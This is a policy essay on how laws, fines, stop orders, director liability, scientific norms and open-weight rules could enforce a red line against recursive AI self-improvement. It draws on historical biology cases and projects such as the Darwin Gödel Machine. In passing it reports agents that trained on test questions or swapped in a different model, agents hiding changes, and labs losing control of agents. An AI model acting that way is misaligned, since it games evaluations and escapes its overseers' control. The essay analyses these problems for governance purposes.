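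The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company more careful about a model it plans to sell. It has less influence on models used only inside the company, which can help build several generations of successors before a customer uses any of them. Even if the ARCH Act let victims trace a disaster back through those generations, the company would have crossed the red line years earlier.

Liability also depends on luck. If the company had sold its model to a publisher instead of a water utility, there would have been no alarms to silence, and the company would have owed nothing for the same careless twenty-minute review.

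## What penalties could attach to crossing the line itself?

A fine for the breach itself removes most of this luck. A speeding driver owes the fine whether or not anyone gets hurt. A company that broke a rule on reviewing its agents' changes could owe one whether it sold the model to a water utility or a publisher. Damages go to the victims and depend on their losses, while fines go to the state, up to a legal maximum. The state also has less to prove, because it doesn't have to trace an injury to one change in a training recipe.

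A penalty for crossing the line requires a rule against crossing it, and no state or EU law yet forbids AI self-improvement. Today's fines apply to related failures, such as not reporting an incident or not following a published safety framework.

### How large are the fines?

California's SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that don't. A start-up founded to automate AI research could therefore fail to report an incident without risking this penalty.

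New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table compares these maximums with a frontier company's revenue and market value. The revenue figure is invented. The market value is Anthropic's after its first day of trading in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

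| Penalty | Maximum | Share of $50 billion in revenue | Share of $1.75 trillion in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 0.00006% |
| New York or Illinois, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% | 0.0002% |
| July FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | 3% | 0.09% |

California's maximum penalty would take about the same share of this company's market value as a six-cent loss would take from a person with $100,000. Market value is a useful comparison because it suggests how much a company might gain from crossing the line. If unsupervised automated research made this company worth just 0.1% more, the gain would be $1.75 billion. Even the EU's maximum fine, imposed with certainty, would be too small to deter the company.

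The AI Act sets a higher maximum fine, 7% of turnover or €35 million, for practices it prohibits outright, such as social scoring. Self-improvement is not one of them. If the EU amended the Act to prohibit it, the maximum fine for this company would rise to $3.5 billion.

The comparison leaves out repeated violations. If the engineer's 400 hurried approvals breached a company's framework, California's maximum penalty would be either $1 million or $400 million, depending on whether a court counted them as one violation or 400. A court would be unlikely to impose the full amount 400 times.

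It also leaves out reputational damage, which could cost far more than any of these fines. A 3.6% fall in the share price, like the one that followed cyberattacks that companies had not disclosed, would cost Anthropic's shareholders $63 billion. But investors might react quite differently to news that a company had found a faster way to build models, even if it had broken a rule to do so.

### Orders to stop

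An order to stop can deter a company that could easily afford a fine, because it takes away what the company gains by crossing the line. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

The summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes two kinds of order. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. It would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

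Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under licensing, an official can refuse approval until the company shows that its model is safe, without having to prove that the company did anything wrong. But if the licence covers only release, a company could still use an unlicensed model internally to build its successors.

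California's November recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their own models, according to the Governor of California. A shutdown order is of little use if the company can't carry it out. The legislature would still have to decide what counts as an emergency and who declares one.

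Members of Congress have proposed other sanctions. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

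### What would an official need to know?

If a Commerce Department official learned about the engineer's twenty-minute review, the Secretary would still have to find that a particular model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk before issuing a final order under the July bill. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, with a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

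The approval log would show that the review was hasty, but not that the model posed such a risk. The official would also need test results on what the model can do, and probably signs that the company couldn't control it, such as changes the model had hidden. The revised bill's category for RSI might make part of the case easier, but the official would probably still have to show that the danger was imminent.

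Requiring the danger to be imminent may be too demanding for a catastrophe that is unlikely but enormous. A 45-day halt that cost a company $2 billion would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, but a judge might not regard such a small chance as imminent.

Much of the evidence about the largest companies could come from independent verifiers. The July bill would give verifiers access to unredacted records at any time and require them to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would need a verifier for this continuing assessment, so for smaller frontier developers, officials would depend more on insiders and incident reports.

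An insider could tell officials which approvals were a formality and where to find the logs. An anonymous tip would rarely justify an order at a hearing, so officials would still need the records. Incident reports would help if an agent had escaped or deceived its developer. However, *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the July bill the government would see many incidents but could act only on large events.

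Getting the records can take longer than an emergency order lasts. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. California sued about six weeks after the subpoena became public, roughly as long as a provisional order would last.

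A numerical limit would require much less evidence. If the law capped a self-improvement loop at 20 rounds and the log showed 31, an official could order a halt without predicting what the model might do. The company would still hold the log, so the official would need either someone to disclose it or a right to inspect it.

### Directors and the duty of oversight

Fines on a company come out of its shareholders' money, so the people who decided to cross the line may lose very little. Delaware corporate law offers one way to hold directors responsible, which is to let shareholders sue them on the company's behalf for breaching their duty of oversight. Under this duty, which dates from the 1996 *Caremark* case, shareholders must prove bad faith rather than carelessness. They have to show that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or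 that they had a system and knowingly ignored its warnings.

Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards already face this exposure over RSI. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against directors of an ice cream company whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before a deadly outbreak. If RSI is as central to an AI company as food safety is to an ice cream maker, its board needs reports on whether people can still control the process. A 2023 case involving McDonald's extended the duty of oversight to officers within their own areas, so the duty could also apply to the executive who approved the training plan.

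No court has applied the doctrine to RSI, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to extend it to software. After hackers used SolarWinds' updates to break into thousands of customers' networks, shareholders sued its directors. The court dismissed the case because the complaint lacked specific facts showing bad faith. Directors are more likely to be held liable when they ignore a legal duty than when they misjudge a business risk. SB 53 therefore strengthens the argument for applying the doctrine to directors of covered companies, which must follow their own frameworks and report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

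SB 53 also makes it harder for directors to say they didn't know. If a researcher reports hurried reviews through the company's anonymous channel, the company must tell its directors about such reports at least once a quarter. One report about one engineer would probably not prove bad faith, but a year of similar reports that the board ignored might.

Even so, these suits rarely succeed, and courts dismiss most of them before trial. The *Caremark* opinion called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Some suits that survive end in settlements, which insurers may pay. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled an oversight suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

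A more basic weakness of duty-of-oversight suits is that they normally compensate the company for its losses. If crossing the line made the company more valuable, there might be nothing to recover, and shareholders would have little reason to sue. A statutory red line would help somewhat, since Delaware courts treat deliberately breaking the law as bad faith even when it is profitable.

### Should executives face prison?

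The main argument for criminal penalties is that prison punishes the person who made the decision, and neither the company nor an insurer can serve the sentence for them. An executive might gain a few million dollars from a violation worth billions to the company, so a modest chance of prison could outweigh the personal gain. Criminal penalties could also deter the head of a start-up that is unable to pay a large fine.

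The main argument against criminal penalties for individuals is that they could make violations harder to discover. Unlike companies, individuals have a constitutional right to refuse to incriminate themselves. If approving the 400 changes could be a crime, the engineer might decline to explain what happened, and colleagues who had also signed off might stay silent. Executives might avoid asking how the work was done. Prosecutors would also have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, usually including intent, which would be difficult when nobody agrees how much human review is enough.

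A law can punish people without proof of intent, but courts accept this more readily when the punishment is light. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who was fined $250 over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant to break the law or that anyone had fallen ill.

Criminal penalties make most sense for conduct that is hard to commit by mistake, such as lying to a regulator or defying an order to stop. The July FRONTIER Act makes wilful violations of an emergency order a crime, punishable by up to 10 years in prison according to PolicyRisk. Fines alone might not be enough. A company that defied an order for 45 days would owe up to $450 million for a single continuing violation, well below the $1.75 billion gain in the earlier example.

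Executives can also face civil claims. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged harms from ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable. The case shows that a state doesn't need a new AI law to pursue an executive, although it doesn't concern self-improvement.

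### What have regulators done so far?

By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the clearest public allegation under SB 53 when it claimed that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to give it a risk tier in each. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers.

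OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework doesn't assess loss of control, so it seems a poor substitute for the missing assessments. Even if the state proved all three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

The Midas Project could make its case by comparing public documents. An outsider couldn't do the same for a promise about reviewing agents' changes to a training recipe, because the records would be internal. Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53, so a watchdog can publish an allegation but can't enforce the law.

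California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face hack. The suit accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks civil penalties and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Barmann (2026), *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The court has not yet decided the case.

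The unfair competition law could help enforce a red line because the state can seek penalties without finding a victim. A company that promised careful human review and didn't provide it might be liable for misleading the public, even if its models hurt nobody. It would be harder to sue on that ground if the company had promised nothing.

Private groups are trying to use the same law to stop frontier development more broadly. In November, Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and about AI that improves itself without human intervention, and asks for a court order rather than money. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs must show they lost money or property because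 of the alleged violation, so the suit could fail before a judge considers whether the research is too dangerous to continue.

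## Can scientific norms restrain academic researchers?

Fines and lawsuits mainly threaten companies. A professor whose AI system crossed a red line on self-improvement would have more to fear from funders, editors and colleagues, who can damage a career without going to court.

A research norm is a shared expectation about which work is acceptable, and scientists enforce it through decisions they have to make anyway. Funders can refuse to pay for an experiment, university committees can stop it before it starts, and journals and conferences can reject the paper. Departments can decline to hire the researcher, and colleagues can stop collaborating. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the university's approval. He had to give up a leadership post and lost federal grants without being convicted of a crime.

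Rejecting a paper or refusing to hire its author happens after the experiment is done, so it can deter researchers only if they expect it. Biologists have tried several times to stop dangerous work earlier.

### The recombinant DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that bacteria carrying such DNA could spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium, the first voluntary one in the history of science, as "universally observed". In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed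 that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines for the research it funded.

Researchers gave up little by obeying the pause. It lasted seven months and covered only a few kinds of experiment, which few laboratories could do. The technique was also so new that no company depended on it. Berg had already put off one of his own experiments, so colleagues could hardly accuse him of trying to hold back rivals.

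Researchers complied less reliably once they were competing to be first. In 1977, a San Francisco group trying to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned about it only months later.

A similar pause would be harder to maintain in AI. The biologists who stopped included nearly everyone able to do the experiments, but if academics gave up work on self-improving AI, companies would continue it.

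### The gene-edited babies

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Most scientists in the field thought it was far too early to try this. Institutional review should have stopped the project, but according to Medical Xpress (2019), a Chinese court later found that the researchers had fabricated ethical review documents. The court also confirmed the birth of a third baby.

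Colleagues did not stop He Jiankui's experiment either. Science's *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019) reported that a public relations specialist who worked for him listed five dozen people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. They included a Nobel laureate and people who had written a major American report on gene editing. Some had urged him not to do it, but nobody raised a public alarm in time. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2020) discusses silence and complicity among the conditions surrounding the births. The silence isn't very surprising. If each of 60 people independently had a 1% chance of speaking out within a year, there would be a 55% chance that none of them did.

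The wording of the norm may have contributed. The American report said in 2017 that trials of this kind might be acceptable under strict conditions, and He Jiankui seems to have believed that his work met them. A red line that permits self-improvement under certain conditions would leave room for an overconfident researcher to make the same judgment.

The state punished He Jiankui. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, or about $400,000, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Reactions to Jail Sentences for “CRISPR Babies” Scientists, and What Comes Next*. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Chinese scientists quoted in Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research* expected the sentences to deter others.

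The conviction was for practising medicine illegally. Chinese bioethicists complained in an article for The Hastings Center that this made a worldwide scandal look like a licensing offence. China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime in itself. Prosecutors pursuing an AI researcher could not rely on a licensing law, because nobody needs a licence to do AI research.

### Mirror life

The effort against mirror life began much earlier in the technology's development. Mirror bacteria would consist of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, so immune systems and predators might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating them. Some had previously worked towards mirror life, and they don't believe anyone is still actively trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders have confirmed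 they will not pay for such research.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for regulation of the key technologies. The line between acceptable and dangerous research is also fairly clear. A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risks of mirror molecules as low and the risks of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high, so chemists can keep doing useful work with the molecules.

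The norm against creating mirror bacteria appears to be holding, but it has hardly been tested. Mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away and no company's future depends on them, so nobody has yet had to give up something nearly within reach.

### Gain-of-function research

Scientists have never agreed on a norm for gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more dangerous or transmissible in order to study it. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, but critics thought a laboratory accident could cause one.

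A US advisory board asked journals to withhold details from two flu papers, then changed its mind, and both were published in 2012. Flu researchers agreed to pause their work for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. In 2014 opposing groups of scientists published rival statements, and the US government stopped funding some of the work for three years. President Trump ordered another halt in 2025.

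Scientists couldn't agree, so the decision passed to the US government, which changed its policy more than once. Its funding rules also didn't apply to laboratories that other countries funded. A norm against self-improving AI would probably face similar disagreement from the start.

### When can a norm hold without a penalty?

A norm is much easier to maintain if people want to follow it whenever they expect others to. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, works out when this would be true of RSI. In the model, each of two parties chooses whether to start RSI. Starting it brings that party a benefit of 1 and both parties expected damage of r. The table shows how much better off a party is starting RSI than holding back.

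| | Other party holds back | Other party goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add up, r = 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A second RSI process adds no risk, r = 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

In the first case, each party does better by going ahead, whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, each gets −0.5 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a norm would need a penalty of more than 0.25 to hold.

In the second case, a party that expects the other to hold back will also hold back, even if there is no penalty for going ahead. But if one party starts, the other has no reason to refrain, because the danger is already there. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each might if they expected the other to. They could both come to expect this out of habit, if small candles had always been safe and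 only large ones were now on sale.

Mirror life probably resembles the second case. Academic work on AI may be closer to the first, with many more players. Suppose 1,000 researchers each gain 1 from publishing a paper on self-improvement, and each paper does 0.002 of damage to each of them. Publishing makes a researcher better off by 0.998, but if everyone publishes, each suffers 2 in damage and ends up with −1. These numbers are invented, but a field could create a serious risk in this way without any single paper looking dangerous enough to reject.

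### What academics publish on self-improving AI

Academics already publish many papers on self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers posted since 2024, 74% of them in 2026. Nearly all study bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external test. Chen, Wang and Qu find the greatest safety concerns in systems that can also change the test, with no human reviewing the result.

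The best-known academic system is probably the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues built it at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI, and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). In each of 80 rounds, the system chose an agent from its archive. The agent studied its test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The system then tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code. Over about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. When the researchers used the original agent to make every change, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the self-improvement mattered.

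The researchers chose their own safety conditions. They ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access, and kept a record of every change. They limited the project to coding benchmarks and did not let the system retrain its underlying language model, though they suggested such retraining as future work. They considered the experiment safe partly because models were limited at the time, which is less reassuring now that models are much more capable.

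The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably crossed the Beijing statement's line. People approved the experiment, but the system made its 80 changes without waiting for anyone to approve each one. By contrast, the engineer who spent twenty minutes on 400 changes looked at a list first.

Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, with a new way of choosing which agents to develop further. In June 2026 Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues introduced the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which makes evaluation part of the improvement loop, so the tests can evolve too. Zhang and colleagues had listed the restriction to specific benchmarks among their safeguards, but safeguards that one team adopts voluntarily don't bind later teams.

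Self-improvement also has its own academic meetings. In April 2026 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement in Rio de Janeiro, which accepted 110 papers. The organisers came from universities and from companies including ByteDance, Tencent and Meta. Their call for papers listed alignment, security and safety as one of six themes. They required researchers to disclose their funding and their use of AI, but set no safety conditions for the experiments. The best papers won prizes, and the speakers included Jeff Clune, a senior member of the Darwin Gödel Machine team. Researchers in this part of the field therefore earn recognition from their peers for the work that a norm would discourage.

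### What conferences, funders and laws require

Conferences could refuse papers on self-improving AI, but their rules give them little reason to. The handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest AI conferences, rules out research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, but the conference's code of ethics has no similar rule on self-improving systems. If researchers break the code, NeurIPS may revoke a paper's publication, inform the researchers' universities and give their names to other conferences.

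In practice, NeurIPS rejects papers over ethics only in rare cases of gross violation, and it has invited researchers in such cases to revise and resubmit their work. Its call for ethics reviewers describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers recommend ways to reduce harm.

A law could change this without a new conference rule. The code already prohibits circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". If a legislature banned certain kinds of self-improvement, and the ban covered universities, the code would probably cover that work too.

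University review boards mainly protect human subjects. Zhang and colleagues noted that their study didn't need a board's approval because it had no human subjects. Oversight in biology is broader. American universities that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee approve the riskier experiments in advance. An AI committee could do the same for experiments in which a system changes itself, but its members would need to understand the work and have no stake in its success.

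Funders are well placed to insist on such a review. A Canadian government research grant and the country's AI chairs programme helped pay for the Darwin Gödel Machine. These funders could refuse to pay for certain experiments, as American funders have done with mirror life. However, companies also sponsor AI research, and an experiment that doesn't train a new model may be cheap enough to run without a special grant.

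Laws on frontier AI mostly do not apply to universities. New York's RAISE Act exempts academic research, and the exemption also covers Empire AI, a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). According to Jones Walker, the act as originally signed denied the exemption to universities that later transferred intellectual property rights to a company. That kind of condition would do little to limit open publication, because companies can learn from a published method without any transfer of rights.

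The EU's AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Darwin Gödel Machine would have fallen outside the state laws even without an exemption, because those laws depend on training compute and the project didn't train a model. University exemptions would matter much more if a legislature copied them into a red line on self-improvement, because a company could then move its riskiest experiments to a university partner.

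### Does openness make academic work safer?

One argument for leaving academics alone is that they publish their work, so a violation would be visible. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn from published work. It examines 114 studies, including 90 that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and codes the evidence each one reported. Research inside companies is much harder to check, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed.

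The audit also suggests that academics have demonstrated less than their papers' titles imply. Only 22% of the 90 studies checked the results of two or more reruns of the full improvement loop. Of the 26 studies that claimed to have improved the procedure for making improvements, only four compared earlier and later procedures from the same starting point with the same budget. A norm that applied to every paper with "self-improving" in its title would therefore cover much work that may not be recursive in any important sense.

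The objection is that publication reveals the work only after it is done and shows others how to do it. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and their results suggest that others could use it with better models. They had developed their best agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. They planned to leave out components that gave agents elevated system access and to include protective settings, but anyone who can edit the code can remove those settings.

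Withholding the details would conflict with the well-established norm that results should be reproducible. NeurIPS expects papers to include enough information for others to reproduce the results, which also lets outsiders check them. The bird flu dispute raised the same problem, and nobody found a practical way to share the details only with people who needed them. Reviewing experiments in advance seems more promising, because a committee could stop the dangerous ones and let researchers publish the rest in full.

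Openness deters only if somebody is willing to act on what it reveals. In the earlier invented example, the university group faced a 5% chance of punishment after detection, but deterring it would have required about 19%. Suppose a funder, a university, a conference and a future employer each had an independent 5% chance of imposing the full penalty. The chance that at least one of them would impose it is 18.5%, which is almost enough. But their decisions wouldn't be independent, because whether other researchers thought the work was wrong would influence all four.

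### Do AI researchers want such a norm?

Some of the most respected people in the field want limits. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urging governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). That July, participants in an assembly of Nobel laureates had issued the Rome Declaration, which calls for measures to prevent fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and, if necessary, halt it (Arms Control Association, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

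Hinton and Bengio also signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute announced in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

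These appeals are mostly about the most advanced systems, so someone could sign all of them and still see nothing wrong with a university project like the Darwin Gödel Machine. Clune, who worked on that project, also wrote a 2024 article with Hinton, Bengio and others on managing extreme AI risks. Zhang, Clune and their colleagues argue that the benefits of their research outweigh its risks, and that self-improvement could eventually make AI systems safer and easier to understand. They prefer safeguards to a norm against the work.

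Other researchers are less worried about catastrophe. When a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, existential threats were not their main concern, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. However, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results are compatible, since people can want to slow AI down for many reasons. But supporting a slowdown at large companies is much easier than refusing to hire a colleague over a paper.

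Even researchers who fear RSI may struggle to agree on a rule. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a working group that had to list the conditions under which RSI would be acceptable. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others, who were also sceptical, filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws in software to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes.

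Conitzer thinks they disagreed mainly because they were imagining different outcomes. They also had to ask what counted as recursive self-improvement, for example whether a process qualified if people approved each step. Conitzer suggests that a clearly defined red line could turn a gradual development into a definite decision. The biologists who paused their work in 1974 had an easier task, because they could name the experiments they wanted to postpone.

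## Can enforcement reach hobbyists who use open weights?

Even a clearly defined red line needs someone to enforce it, and hobbyists have no university, funder or employer to do so.

Suppose a web developer leaves an AI agent running overnight on a gaming computer at home. The agent edits the training code of a small language model, tests each edit for five minutes and keeps the ones that help. By morning it has run about 100 experiments, and nobody else knows about them.

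Every means of enforcement is weaker against a hobbyist than against a company. The web developer has no colleagues who could report the project, and the project is far too small for the reporting laws to cover. The developer also couldn't pay a large damages award, and would lose little if AI researchers disapproved, because they build websites for a living.

Many hobbyists are easy to find because they post their results online. They see nothing wrong with the work, and it is currently legal. A ban would persuade some of them to stop, but others would probably continue without posting their results.

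### Open-source exemptions in European law

The EU's AI Act exempts most of what hobbyists do. It places no duties on people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and it doesn't cover research on a model before the model reaches the market.

A hobbyist who publishes an improved model could in principle become its provider, the EU AI Act's term for the party responsible for it. But under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens only if the changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the hobbyist would have to use more than 10²⁴, which would take eight H100 chips about 11 years.

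The Act also exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model or if it poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of a model that large must assess and reduce the risks even if it gives the weights away. The Act therefore puts some responsibility on companies that release powerful models, but hardly any on the people who download them.

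The new Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Suppose the web developer publishes a model for free, a company builds it into a heating controller, and the controller starts a fire. The family can claim against the company but not, under the directive, against the developer. The exemption doesn't cover software supplied for money or, usually, for personal data. A company that gives away weights to attract paying customers might also fall outside it, though a court would have to decide whether the release was commercial.

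### What can a hobbyist do in late 2026?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the leading open-weight model on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

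Other measurements give a longer gap. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts the average gap since January at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the October gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so 93 days may be an underestimate. Raschka also notes that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

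A hobbyist can download the best open-weight models but can't run them at home. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they would need 550 gigabytes of memory, while a top gaming card has 32. The hobbyist would have to rent a machine or use a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks.

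That is enough to automate some research. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, published autoresearch, a 630-line program that trains a small language model on one graphics chip. An AI agent modifies the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps or discards the change, and repeats (Karpathy, 2026). *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%.

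Others soon repeated the experiment. Red Hat (2026), a software company, left an agent alone for 24 hours. The agent ran 198 experiments, kept 29 changes and reduced the model's prediction error by 2.3%. The blogger whenibuild describes running about 20 experiments on a MacBook Air, training a model on simple children's stories, in *I Trained a Model Using Karpathy's Autoresearch*.

More ambitious software is also free to download. In *RSI-Master*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2026) used agents running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to turn a raw model with four billion parameters into a more useful one. Its average score on seven tests rose from 28 to 54. The version made by human developers scored 66, so the agents achieved about 69% of the human improvement. The researchers work at universities, but they published their code, and the model they improved is small enough to run on a gaming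 graphics card.

The agents' actions also had to be restricted, because agents in earlier tests had trained on the test questions or substituted a different model. Some of the gains hobbyists report may be illusory for the same reason.

None of these projects produced a model nearly capable enough to replace the agent that trained it. Kahn points out that Karpathy's agent was improving a different and much less sophisticated model, and the same is true of the agents in *RSI-Master*. Under the Beijing statement's wording, a system that builds something much weaker than itself has not created one "of similar or greater ability", though a hobbyist who copied the Darwin Gödel Machine might cross that line.

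### Is small-scale self-improvement dangerous enough to ban?

The main reason to leave hobbyists alone is that they have little computing power. Eight H100s would take about 1,100 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. Good ideas don't remove this limit, because testing them also takes computing power. *Athanor* (2026), which describes an open system for automated research, notes that testing a single hypothesis can take hours of chip time.

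Today's agents are also imperfect researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence in a new evaluation that it can't. If a few chips were enough for recursive self-improvement (RSI), a company with 100,000 chips and a better model would probably have achieved it first.

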